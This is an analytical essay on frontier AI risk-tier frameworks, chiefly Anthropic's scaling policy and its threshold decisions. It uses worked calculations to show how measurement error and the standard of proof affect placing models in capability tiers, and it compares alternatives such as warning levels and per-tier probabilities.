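Anthropic's decisions suggest that it will move a model across the lower boundary because of doubt alone, but needs something closer to proof at the upper one. Its rules account for part of this difference. Under the rule that Anthropic described in May 2025, a model had to receive stricter safeguards unless the company had determined that it was sufficiently far below the threshold. A model near the border, as Anthropic described Mythos 5, would not have met that condition. Under the policy that applied to Mythos 5, however, a model reaches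 the threshold for automated AI research only if Anthropic determines that the model can replace the company's researchers or that AI is dramatically speeding up progress.

At least some of the difference has an innocent explanation. The upper thresholds describe much greater abilities, so models have probably been further from them. Anthropic also had specific evidence of weaknesses in Mythos 5, such as its lack of new ideas, which is better than just lacking evidence that it had crossed the threshold. Distance from the threshold is a good explanation for Opus 4 in 2025, but a weaker one for a model that Anthropic itself considered close to the threshold.

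A second explanation is that the higher tier required relatively little extra from Anthropic. The company was already preparing Opus 4's safeguards and expected them to add only moderately to the computing needed to run the model. Crossing the next threshold would have required far more. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, described the consequences in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a February 2026 post giving his personal views.

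Karnofsky writes that people generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed attackers at the upper thresholds. Anthropic's leadership thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have that protection ready in time without pausing AI development, potentially for years, or slowing it just as severely. Declaring that a model had crossed CBRN-4 could therefore have severely damaged the company, and Karnofsky thought it would have done little to benefit the public.

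He says this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure and wished the company weren't in that position.

His description of the pressure is fairly convincing, because it is embarrassing for an Anthropic employee to admit. But it also supports his case for the new policy, which he had spent about a year promoting. His view that the decisions were reasonable is weaker evidence, since he advised the company on its policy and gives no details of individual cases. Even if every decision was reasonable, pressure could have affected them, because when the evidence is ambiguous, a company can reach the convenient conclusion every time and still have a defensible argument for each one.

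The February 2026 rewrite removed the implied commitment to pause. If the pressure came mainly from that commitment, Anthropic should have become more willing to place models in the upper tier, but it still placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 in June. We can't tell from that decision how much the old policy had affected earlier ones, because Anthropic had also changed the definition of CB-2 by then, and admitting that a model could replace scarce weapons experts might still harm the company in other ways.

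### When a higher standard of proof is reasonable

A developer can reasonably ask for more evidence before taking a more expensive precaution. In a simple calculation, it should apply a safeguard when

p > C/H

where p is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, C is the cost of the safeguard, and H is the harm that the safeguard would prevent if the model had crossed. Suppose that at the lower boundary C is 1 and H is 20. The developer should act if there is more than a 5% chance that the model has crossed. If the harm at the upper boundary is ten times as great (200) but the safeguard is a pause costing 100, the developer should wait until the chance is above 50%.

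Karnofsky's argument about other companies further weakens the case for a pause. If three-quarters of the harm would happen anyway because competitors kept releasing similar models, a pause by one company would prevent only 50 units of harm, less than the 100 units lost by pausing. The company would therefore not pause even if it were certain that its model belonged in the higher tier. Every company could make the same calculation, although a pause by all of them might be worthwhile. Karnofsky doesn't think the current competition works this way, because he expects some companies to see a rival's pause as an opportunity.

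The calculation also depends on whose losses count. A pause mostly hurts the company and its customers, whereas a biological attack could hurt anyone. If the company gives its own losses too much weight, it will demand too much evidence before acting. This problem is greatest at the upper boundary, where both the possible harm and the company's losses are largest.

### Whether precaution pushes every model upward

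One objection to precautionary placement is that applying it at every boundary would keep moving models up until most of them were in tiers meant for much more dangerous systems. To see the size of this effect in the invented test, suppose the developer places a model in the higher tier unless its score is at least 6.6 points below the boundary, a margin that allows for random error with 95% confidence. The working boundaries then fall from 40 and 60 to 33.4 and 53.4.

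If models are spread evenly along the scale, this precaution places about a third of those that truly belong in the middle tier in the highest one, compared with about 8% without it. It also reduces the chance of placing a model just above the upper boundary too low, from almost 50% to about 5%.

The effect is much larger if the developer also allows for incomplete elicitation. Suppose it adds a 12-point margin for this, but its testers had drawn out everything the models could do. The upper working boundary would fall to 41.4, and about 88% of the models that belong in the middle tier would be placed in the highest. Most of the models placed in the middle tier would belong in the lowest.

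The objection is therefore right that precaution can push many models into higher tiers, especially when the margins are large compared with the tiers. But a fixed margin lowers every boundary by the same amount, so a very weak model still stays in the lowest tier. Placing a model too high also does limited harm if the extra safeguards impose little burden. Anthropic's filters for biological weapons, for example, cover a narrow range of requests, although they sometimes block legitimate ones.

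Precaution is much harder to sustain if the next tier requires a pause. A developer that followed the rule consistently might have to stop work on a model well below the threshold, which would give it a strong reason to weaken the rule or redefine the threshold. Deciding on individual safeguards separately from the tier avoids some of this problem. With Mythos 5, Anthropic restricted biology research while it was still unsure whether the model had crossed the CB-2 threshold. A developer could make this approach more dependable by stating in advance how much evidence would trigger each safeguard, with less required for filters than for a pause.

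## Whether a ladder of tiers claims more precision than the tests provide

When a developer reports that a model is "CB-1 but not CB-2", it implies that it has located the model between two lines. The charge against ladders is that present tests can't do this. It can be set out in four steps:

1. A ladder is useful only if developers can place models on it.
2. To place a model, a developer needs an error smaller than the distance between neighbouring thresholds.
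3. The error of present evaluations is larger than that distance.
4. The labels on a ladder therefore imply knowledge that nobody has.

People who favour tiers accept part of this. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held to prepare a common standard for tiers. It says that tiering requires developers to measure risk with "sufficient precision" to classify a system. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argues more broadly that companies' frameworks leave dangerous gaps, and it invites companies that think the chance of catastrophe is acceptably low to put numbers on that belief.

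### The zone of ambiguity

The best evidence that tiers imply more precision than the tests provide comes from Anthropic, which has used tiers since 2023. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some of its models had clearly approached a threshold, but it remained substantially uncertain whether they had passed it, and the science of evaluation could not resolve that uncertainty. Anthropic gave the example of a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where quick tests don't provide strong evidence either way.

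Holden Karnofsky describes the same gap in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. His "grey zone" begins when a company can no longer make a good case that risks are low, and ends when it can make a broadly compelling case that they are high. He thinks the zone could be vast and expects to spend a long time in it. Anthropic entered it with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. More than nine months later, after helping fund a large laboratory trial, the company still had no compelling evidence of high risk.

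Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had to apply ASL-3 safeguards to a model unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below a threshold. A model could therefore receive those safeguards without Anthropic having determined which tier it belonged in.

The grey zone shows that the boundaries between tiers are blurred, but a tier with blurred edges can still have a clear middle. The tiers are too fine for the tests only if the blur is as wide as a tier. Claude Mythos 5.1 is closer to direct evidence of this, because Anthropic had doubts about it at both boundaries of a tier. If a model is in both grey zones at once, the developer can't confidently rule out that tier or either of its neighbours.

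However, the doubt at CB-1 is whether the model can get a beginner through a practical project, while the doubt at CB-2 is whether it can replace a leading specialist's ideas and judgement. These are different abilities, and a model might become very useful to experts before it could reliably guide a beginner. In that case the grey zones overlap because the thresholds are not on a single scale, so there is no distance between them to compare with the error. This undermines the claim that the error exceeds the distance, but the label is still misleading because it implies that one threshold comes before the other.

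The claim is also weaker in some areas than in others. In cybersecurity, OpenAI needed only 25 days of testing to find that Astra had crossed its highest threshold. One common argument for the claim also applies to policies with a single trigger. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* argues that evaluations can never set an upper bound on capability. If so, they could not rule out the higher tier however far apart the thresholds were, and they could not show that a model was below a single trigger either.

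### What version 3 changed

Karnofsky thinks the old ladder was trying to do three jobs at once. It recommended what the whole industry should do, provided a framework for public risk assessment, and pushed Anthropic to build safeguards quickly. Version 3 separates them:

- A table of recommendations describes what would keep risk low if every developer followed it. Anthropic lists its own plans in a separate column and does not promise to meet the recommendations alone.
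- Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months, describe the overall risk from its models. Outside experts must review them in certain circumstances.
- A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for safeguards. Anthropic grades its own progress and can change the goals.

The table of recommendations still sets out a ladder of tiers. At CB-1, Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft of a model's files. At CB-2, it recommends security that would probably stop even well-resourced attackers. Its own plan adds much less at CB-2, where it promises only to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses. For future models, it asks developers to argue that their safeguards are good enough, because it found fixed lists of controls too rigid. It acknowledges that developers may disagree about what makes a good argument.

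Under these changes, placing a model in the wrong tier has smaller consequences for Anthropic, but placement is no easier. Karnofsky expects companies to find it easier to be honest when their conclusions no longer have excessive consequences for them. That seems plausible, but Anthropic must still place its models, because each Risk Report has to discuss whether they have crossed the thresholds.

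### One boundary or several

A single trigger has the same error at its one boundary as a ladder has at each of its boundaries, though it seems more modest. Karnofsky's account counts against both. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that a company would cross early enough to avoid imposing serious risk, yet late enough for its evidence to persuade governments.

Anthropic's experience with automated AI research also suggests that one threshold is no easier to apply than two. In 2025, it had one threshold for automating entry-level work and another for dramatically accelerating progress. Version 3 has a single threshold, which Anthropic has reworded twice. Under the second rewording, in July 2026, steady or slowing overall progress does not cross the threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Anthropic says the threshold "has proven difficult to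 operationalize" and suggests that earlier thresholds, or ones that are easier to measure, may be sensible, though adding them would bring back a ladder of tiers.

The number of boundaries matters less than it seems, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose models are spread evenly along a scale of length L, and scores are unbiased with standard error s. Let J be the loss from applying the full set of safeguards to a model that doesn't need it, or from omitting it for a model that does. A framework with k boundaries divides the safeguards into k equal steps, so the loss from each wrong step is J/k.

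At any one boundary, the chance that a randomly chosen model scores on the wrong side is about 0.8s/L. Adding up the k boundaries gives an expected loss of

k × (0.8s/L) × (J/k) = 0.8sJ/L

A ladder produces more errors than a single trigger, but each error is smaller in the same proportion, so the k cancels out. The table uses a 100-point scale and a standard error of 4.

| Boundaries | Wrong crossings per 100 models | Loss from each | Expected loss per model | Average mismatch if need rises steadily |
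|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | J | 0.032J | 0.25J |
| 2 | 6.4 | J/2 | 0.032J | 0.13J |
| 4 | 12.8 | J/4 | 0.032J | 0.07J |
| 10 | 31.9 | J/10 | 0.032J | 0.04J |

A bias that is the same at every boundary doesn't change this result. If every score were 12 points too low, each boundary would misplace 12% of models, and the expected loss would be 0.12J however many boundaries there were.

The expected loss compares each model only with its correct tier in the same framework. A single trigger at 50 therefore counts as correct when it gives a model at 49 no safeguards and a model at 51 all of them. The last column instead shows the average difference between the safeguards models need and those they receive, assuming that the need rises steadily from none at 0 to the full set at 100. The boundaries are placed where they would work best, at 50 for a single trigger and at 25 and 75 for two boundaries.

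With ten boundaries, each tier is 10 points wide, or 2.5 standard errors. Tiers would need to be 3.9 standard errors wide to place even a model in the middle of one with 95% reliability. About three models in ten end up in the wrong tier, nearly always a neighbouring one, yet their safeguards match their needs much better than under a single trigger. A ladder can therefore help a developer choose better safeguards even when the error is too large to show reliably which tier a model belongs in.

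### Steep harm, fixed costs and trust

A single boundary and several perform equally well only under some generous assumptions. One is that leaving out a needed safeguard is as bad as applying an unneeded one, which is unlikely if the harm rises steeply.

In the earlier invented test, with boundaries at 40 and 60, the ladder leaves 1.6 out of 100 models without upper-tier safeguards they need and applies those safeguards needlessly to another 1.6. A single trigger at 40 that brings in all the safeguards at once would almost never leave a model above 60 without them, because such a model is at least five standard errors past the trigger, but it would apply the upper-tier safeguards needlessly to 20 models. The single trigger is better than the ladder if leaving out needed safeguards is more than about 11.5 times as bad as applying them needlessly, which could easily be true for weapons that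 could kill very large numbers of people.

A safety margin gives most of this protection with fewer needless safeguards. If the developer acts 6.6 points below the upper boundary, fewer than 0.1 models in 100 lack safeguards they need, and about 6.7 get safeguards they don't need. Steeply rising harm is therefore a reason to prefer a single low trigger only when the margin would have to be about as wide as the tier. This could happen at an upper boundary where testers don't know how much ability they have failed to elicit.

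Fixed costs are a reason not to have many tiers, because each boundary may need its own tests, experts and safeguards. If need rose steadily and each boundary added 2% of J to the cost of handling a model, three or four boundaries would be best. Ten would be worse than two, and one would be worst of all.

Even one security upgrade can require a lot of work, however small the company. Painter (2025), who is METR's policy director and advises companies on their frameworks, gives an example in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*: a frontier developer with about 30 people might have to halt its research and move the whole team onto security. But a single trigger with the same security requirement would impose the same burden, and a ladder might let the company postpone it until its models became more dangerous.

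Errors can also make people trust the labels less. If a developer tested every model twice on the invented scale, the two results would put about 4.5% of models in different tiers if the scale had one boundary, and 9% if it had two. Outsiders might think a model had become safer when only its score had changed. Tech Policy Press' *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* calls for ways to hold developers accountable when they place a model in too low a tier. With more boundaries, developers would have more such errors to explain, even if each did less harm.

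Changes in wording make labels harder to compare over time. In version 3.0, Anthropic's upper threshold for chemical and biological weapons concerned damage far beyond that of COVID-19. By version 3.4, damage comparable to COVID-19 was enough, but the model had to replace scarce specialists rather than just help a team significantly, as before. Two models placed "below the upper threshold" a few months apart were therefore judged by different standards.

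Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to act. It now says its internal uncertainty weakened its case to them. This is the most serious practical problem with ambiguous labels, though a single ambiguous threshold would have caused it too. Developers can reduce misunderstanding by stating with every label whether they found the capability or only failed to rule it out.

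### Tiers as a plan for safeguards

Developers can also use tiers to plan the order of safeguards without claiming to measure anything. Painter describes thresholds as a roadmap of the protections a company will need if particular abilities arrive. People who disagree about how fast AI will progress can still agree on such a plan. Painter says he has seen companies devote more staff and attention to security because of their frameworks, since executives realise that missing safeguards could one day delay new models.

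Karnofsky believes the ASL-3 standard had a similar effect at Anthropic, leading the company to make its models more resistant to attempts to bypass their safeguards on dangerous topics than they would otherwise have been. The work needed cooperation from many teams with other priorities, and having a public goal helped to secure it. This benefit didn't depend on proof that any model had crossed the threshold, which suggests that a ladder can be useful even when developers can't place models on it.

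The next step up was much less useful. Karnofsky found the goals for ASL-4 "daunting and abstract", and the urgency that had driven work on ASL-3 had gone. Staff had also disagreed about what ASL-3 security required, including whether it had to stop sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing a model. A ladder can therefore help a company plan its next safeguards if they are clearly defined and achievable, but it is a poor guide to later steps.

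The charge of false precision also applies more to labels for capabilities than to labels for safeguards. "ASL-3" now refers only to a group of safeguards, and an auditor could check whether a model has them. "CB-1" describes what a model can do, which is much harder to check. A developer could therefore announce that a model has ASL-3 protections without implying that anyone knows exactly how dangerous the model is.

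### Fewer and wider tiers

Moving the thresholds further apart is one way to fix a ladder of tiers. *Responsible Scaling*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), tentatively suggests setting the ASL-3 threshold two orders of magnitude below the ASL-4 threshold. Both thresholds would apply to the risk before safeguards. If the upper threshold were a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the lower one would be 1 in a million.

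Even a hundredfold tier may not be very wide compared with the uncertainty. Gryphon Scientific's range for accidental pandemics, for example, spans a factor of about 23. A range that wide would fit inside a hundredfold tier only if its centre fell in roughly the middle third of the tier on a logarithmic scale, and it could not fit inside a tenfold tier at all.

Wider tiers require less precise tests overall because fewer models are close to a boundary, but placing a model that is close to one takes just as much precision. The step between tiers is also larger, so a wrong placement has worse consequences and the developer has more reason to avoid finding that a model has crossed a boundary. OpenAI accepted this trade-off when it went from four levels to two, while Google DeepMind added a level.

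Caputo and colleagues would instead keep the tiers and add safety buffers sized to the measurement error. The buffers would be larger at higher tiers, where developers would also need stronger evidence to shrink them. This would reward developers for improving their tests, since a smaller error would allow a smaller buffer. But if the error is large compared with a tier, the buffer fills most of that tier, and few models are ever placed there.

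### Warning levels between thresholds

Another repair is to keep CB-1 and CB-2 but add warning levels between them, tied to results that a trial can measure, such as how long a team takes to finish a task and how often a person has to correct the model. The argument for this starts from the fact that a developer needs evidence about the whole process of making a novel weapon to conclude that a model has crossed CB-2, but can point to one missing or uncertain step to conclude that it has not. Evaluators can therefore lean towards "not crossed" without acting in bad faith.

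Suppose a model can do all eight steps of a project. If evaluators have a 90% chance of recognising its ability at each step, independently of the other steps, they have only a 43% chance of recognising it at all eight, so more than half of such models would appear unable to complete the project.

A weapons project can fail at a single point, so testers have good reason to conclude that a model falls short if they have shown that it can't do an essential step and that the team couldn't do that step another way. The imbalance is a problem when nobody has tested the step properly, as with the biological designs from Claude Mythos 5. Developers could reduce it without adding tiers by reporting separately which steps a model failed and which remain uncertain.

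Warning levels reverse the imbalance, because a single worrying result can bring in more safeguards, but they also produce more false alarms. If eight independent triggers each have a 5% chance of going off wrongly, there is a 34% chance that at least one will. That may be acceptable if a trigger adds only a narrow filter, but not if it leads to a pause.

These levels need more tests, but the developer no longer has to work out from each result whether someone could complete a whole weapon. Small trials would still limit precision. If teams' completion times had a standard deviation of 30% of their average, a trial with five teams would estimate that average with a 95% margin of about plus or minus 37%. The time needed without AI can be even less certain. In Mythos 5's crop-disease exercise, for example, the graders' range was 40 to 95 working days, so a trigger of 60 days would have left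 the result unclear.

A measurable trigger also leaves the developer to decide how much saved time is dangerous. But if the developer decides this in advance, it can't choose a more convenient threshold after seeing the results. Anthropic chose to add extra restrictions on biology research to Mythos 5, but a warning level could have required them.

Painter suggests that some triggers could depend on how much people use AI systems or on reports of incidents, instead of on capability tests. For automated AI research, a company might find it easier to measure its own use of AI than its model's ability to replace researchers. Incident reports are a poor trigger for biological weapons risks, because the warning might come only after the harm.

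### The highest tier that any indicator suggests

A developer with several indicators of danger could assign the highest tier that any of them suggests. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose such a rule for deciding who may use an AI system. They give each system four provisional tiers, based on its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its field (D), and its purpose and safety record (S). The final tier is

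T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

A moderately capable system that works for long periods without supervision could therefore end up in the top tier. If the developer has not shown that a system meets its tier's safety requirements, Toh and Jain would give the system the narrowest access in that tier or move it up one tier until the developer supplies evidence.

This avoids putting different kinds of danger on a single scale. Some indicators are also much easier to establish than uplift. Toh and Jain note that a developer can measure a model's training computation before training, although this is only a rough guide to capability. Whether a person must approve each action is partly a design choice.

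When indicators are noisy, a rule that assigns the highest tier reached on any indicator tends to place systems too high. Suppose a system is one standard error below a boundary on each of four independent indicators. Each indicator alone would place it too high 16% of the time, but the rule would do so 50% of the time. To keep that chance at 5%, the system would have to be about 2.2 standard errors below the boundary on every indicator, compared with 1.64 for a single test.

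The rule therefore needs more resolution than a single test does to avoid placing systems too high, but it can need less to avoid placing them too low, because one indicator can detect a danger that another misses. If a system is one standard error above the boundary on all four indicators, they will all miss it less than 0.1% of the time. This benefit mostly disappears if only one indicator can reveal the danger, or if the same weak elicitation lowers all the scores together.

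### A probability for each tier

A developer could report how likely the model is to belong in each tier instead of choosing one. Caputo and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which tiers are defined by the chance of a given amount of harm. In their illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable, but a 5% chance might not be. For risks whose estimates have unacceptably large error bars, they would use representative scenarios instead, assigning the top tier to a complete scenario and lower tiers to partial ones.

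On the invented test with boundaries at 40 and 60, scores of 42 and 56 both fall in the middle tier. If all levels were equally likely before the test, the model that scored 42 would have a 31% chance of belonging in the lowest tier, and the model that scored 56 would have a 16% chance of belonging in the highest. A developer could use these probabilities to decide on each safeguard separately. For example, a 16% chance that a model belongs in the highest tier might justify adding a cheap filter but not pausing development.

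This approach needs the least resolution, because a less precise test gives probabilities that are more spread out. But the developer has to know how large the test's errors are, including its bias. If the score of 56 were 6 points too low, the chance that the model belonged in the highest tier would be 69%, and if it were 12 points too low, 98%. Anthropic dropped its sixfold safety margin partly because it couldn't make confident estimates of this kind, so its probabilities would depend heavily on assumptions about elicitation.

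Developers also can't easily check these probabilities against events, because the harms are rare. A report of "16%" could imply more precision than the label "middle tier". If the developer doesn't know whether its scores are 0 or 12 points too low, it should report a range from 16% to 98%. That would at least answer MIRI's request for numbers that others can criticise. It would also show readers that the doubt comes mostly from elicitation, so more runs of the same test would not resolve it.
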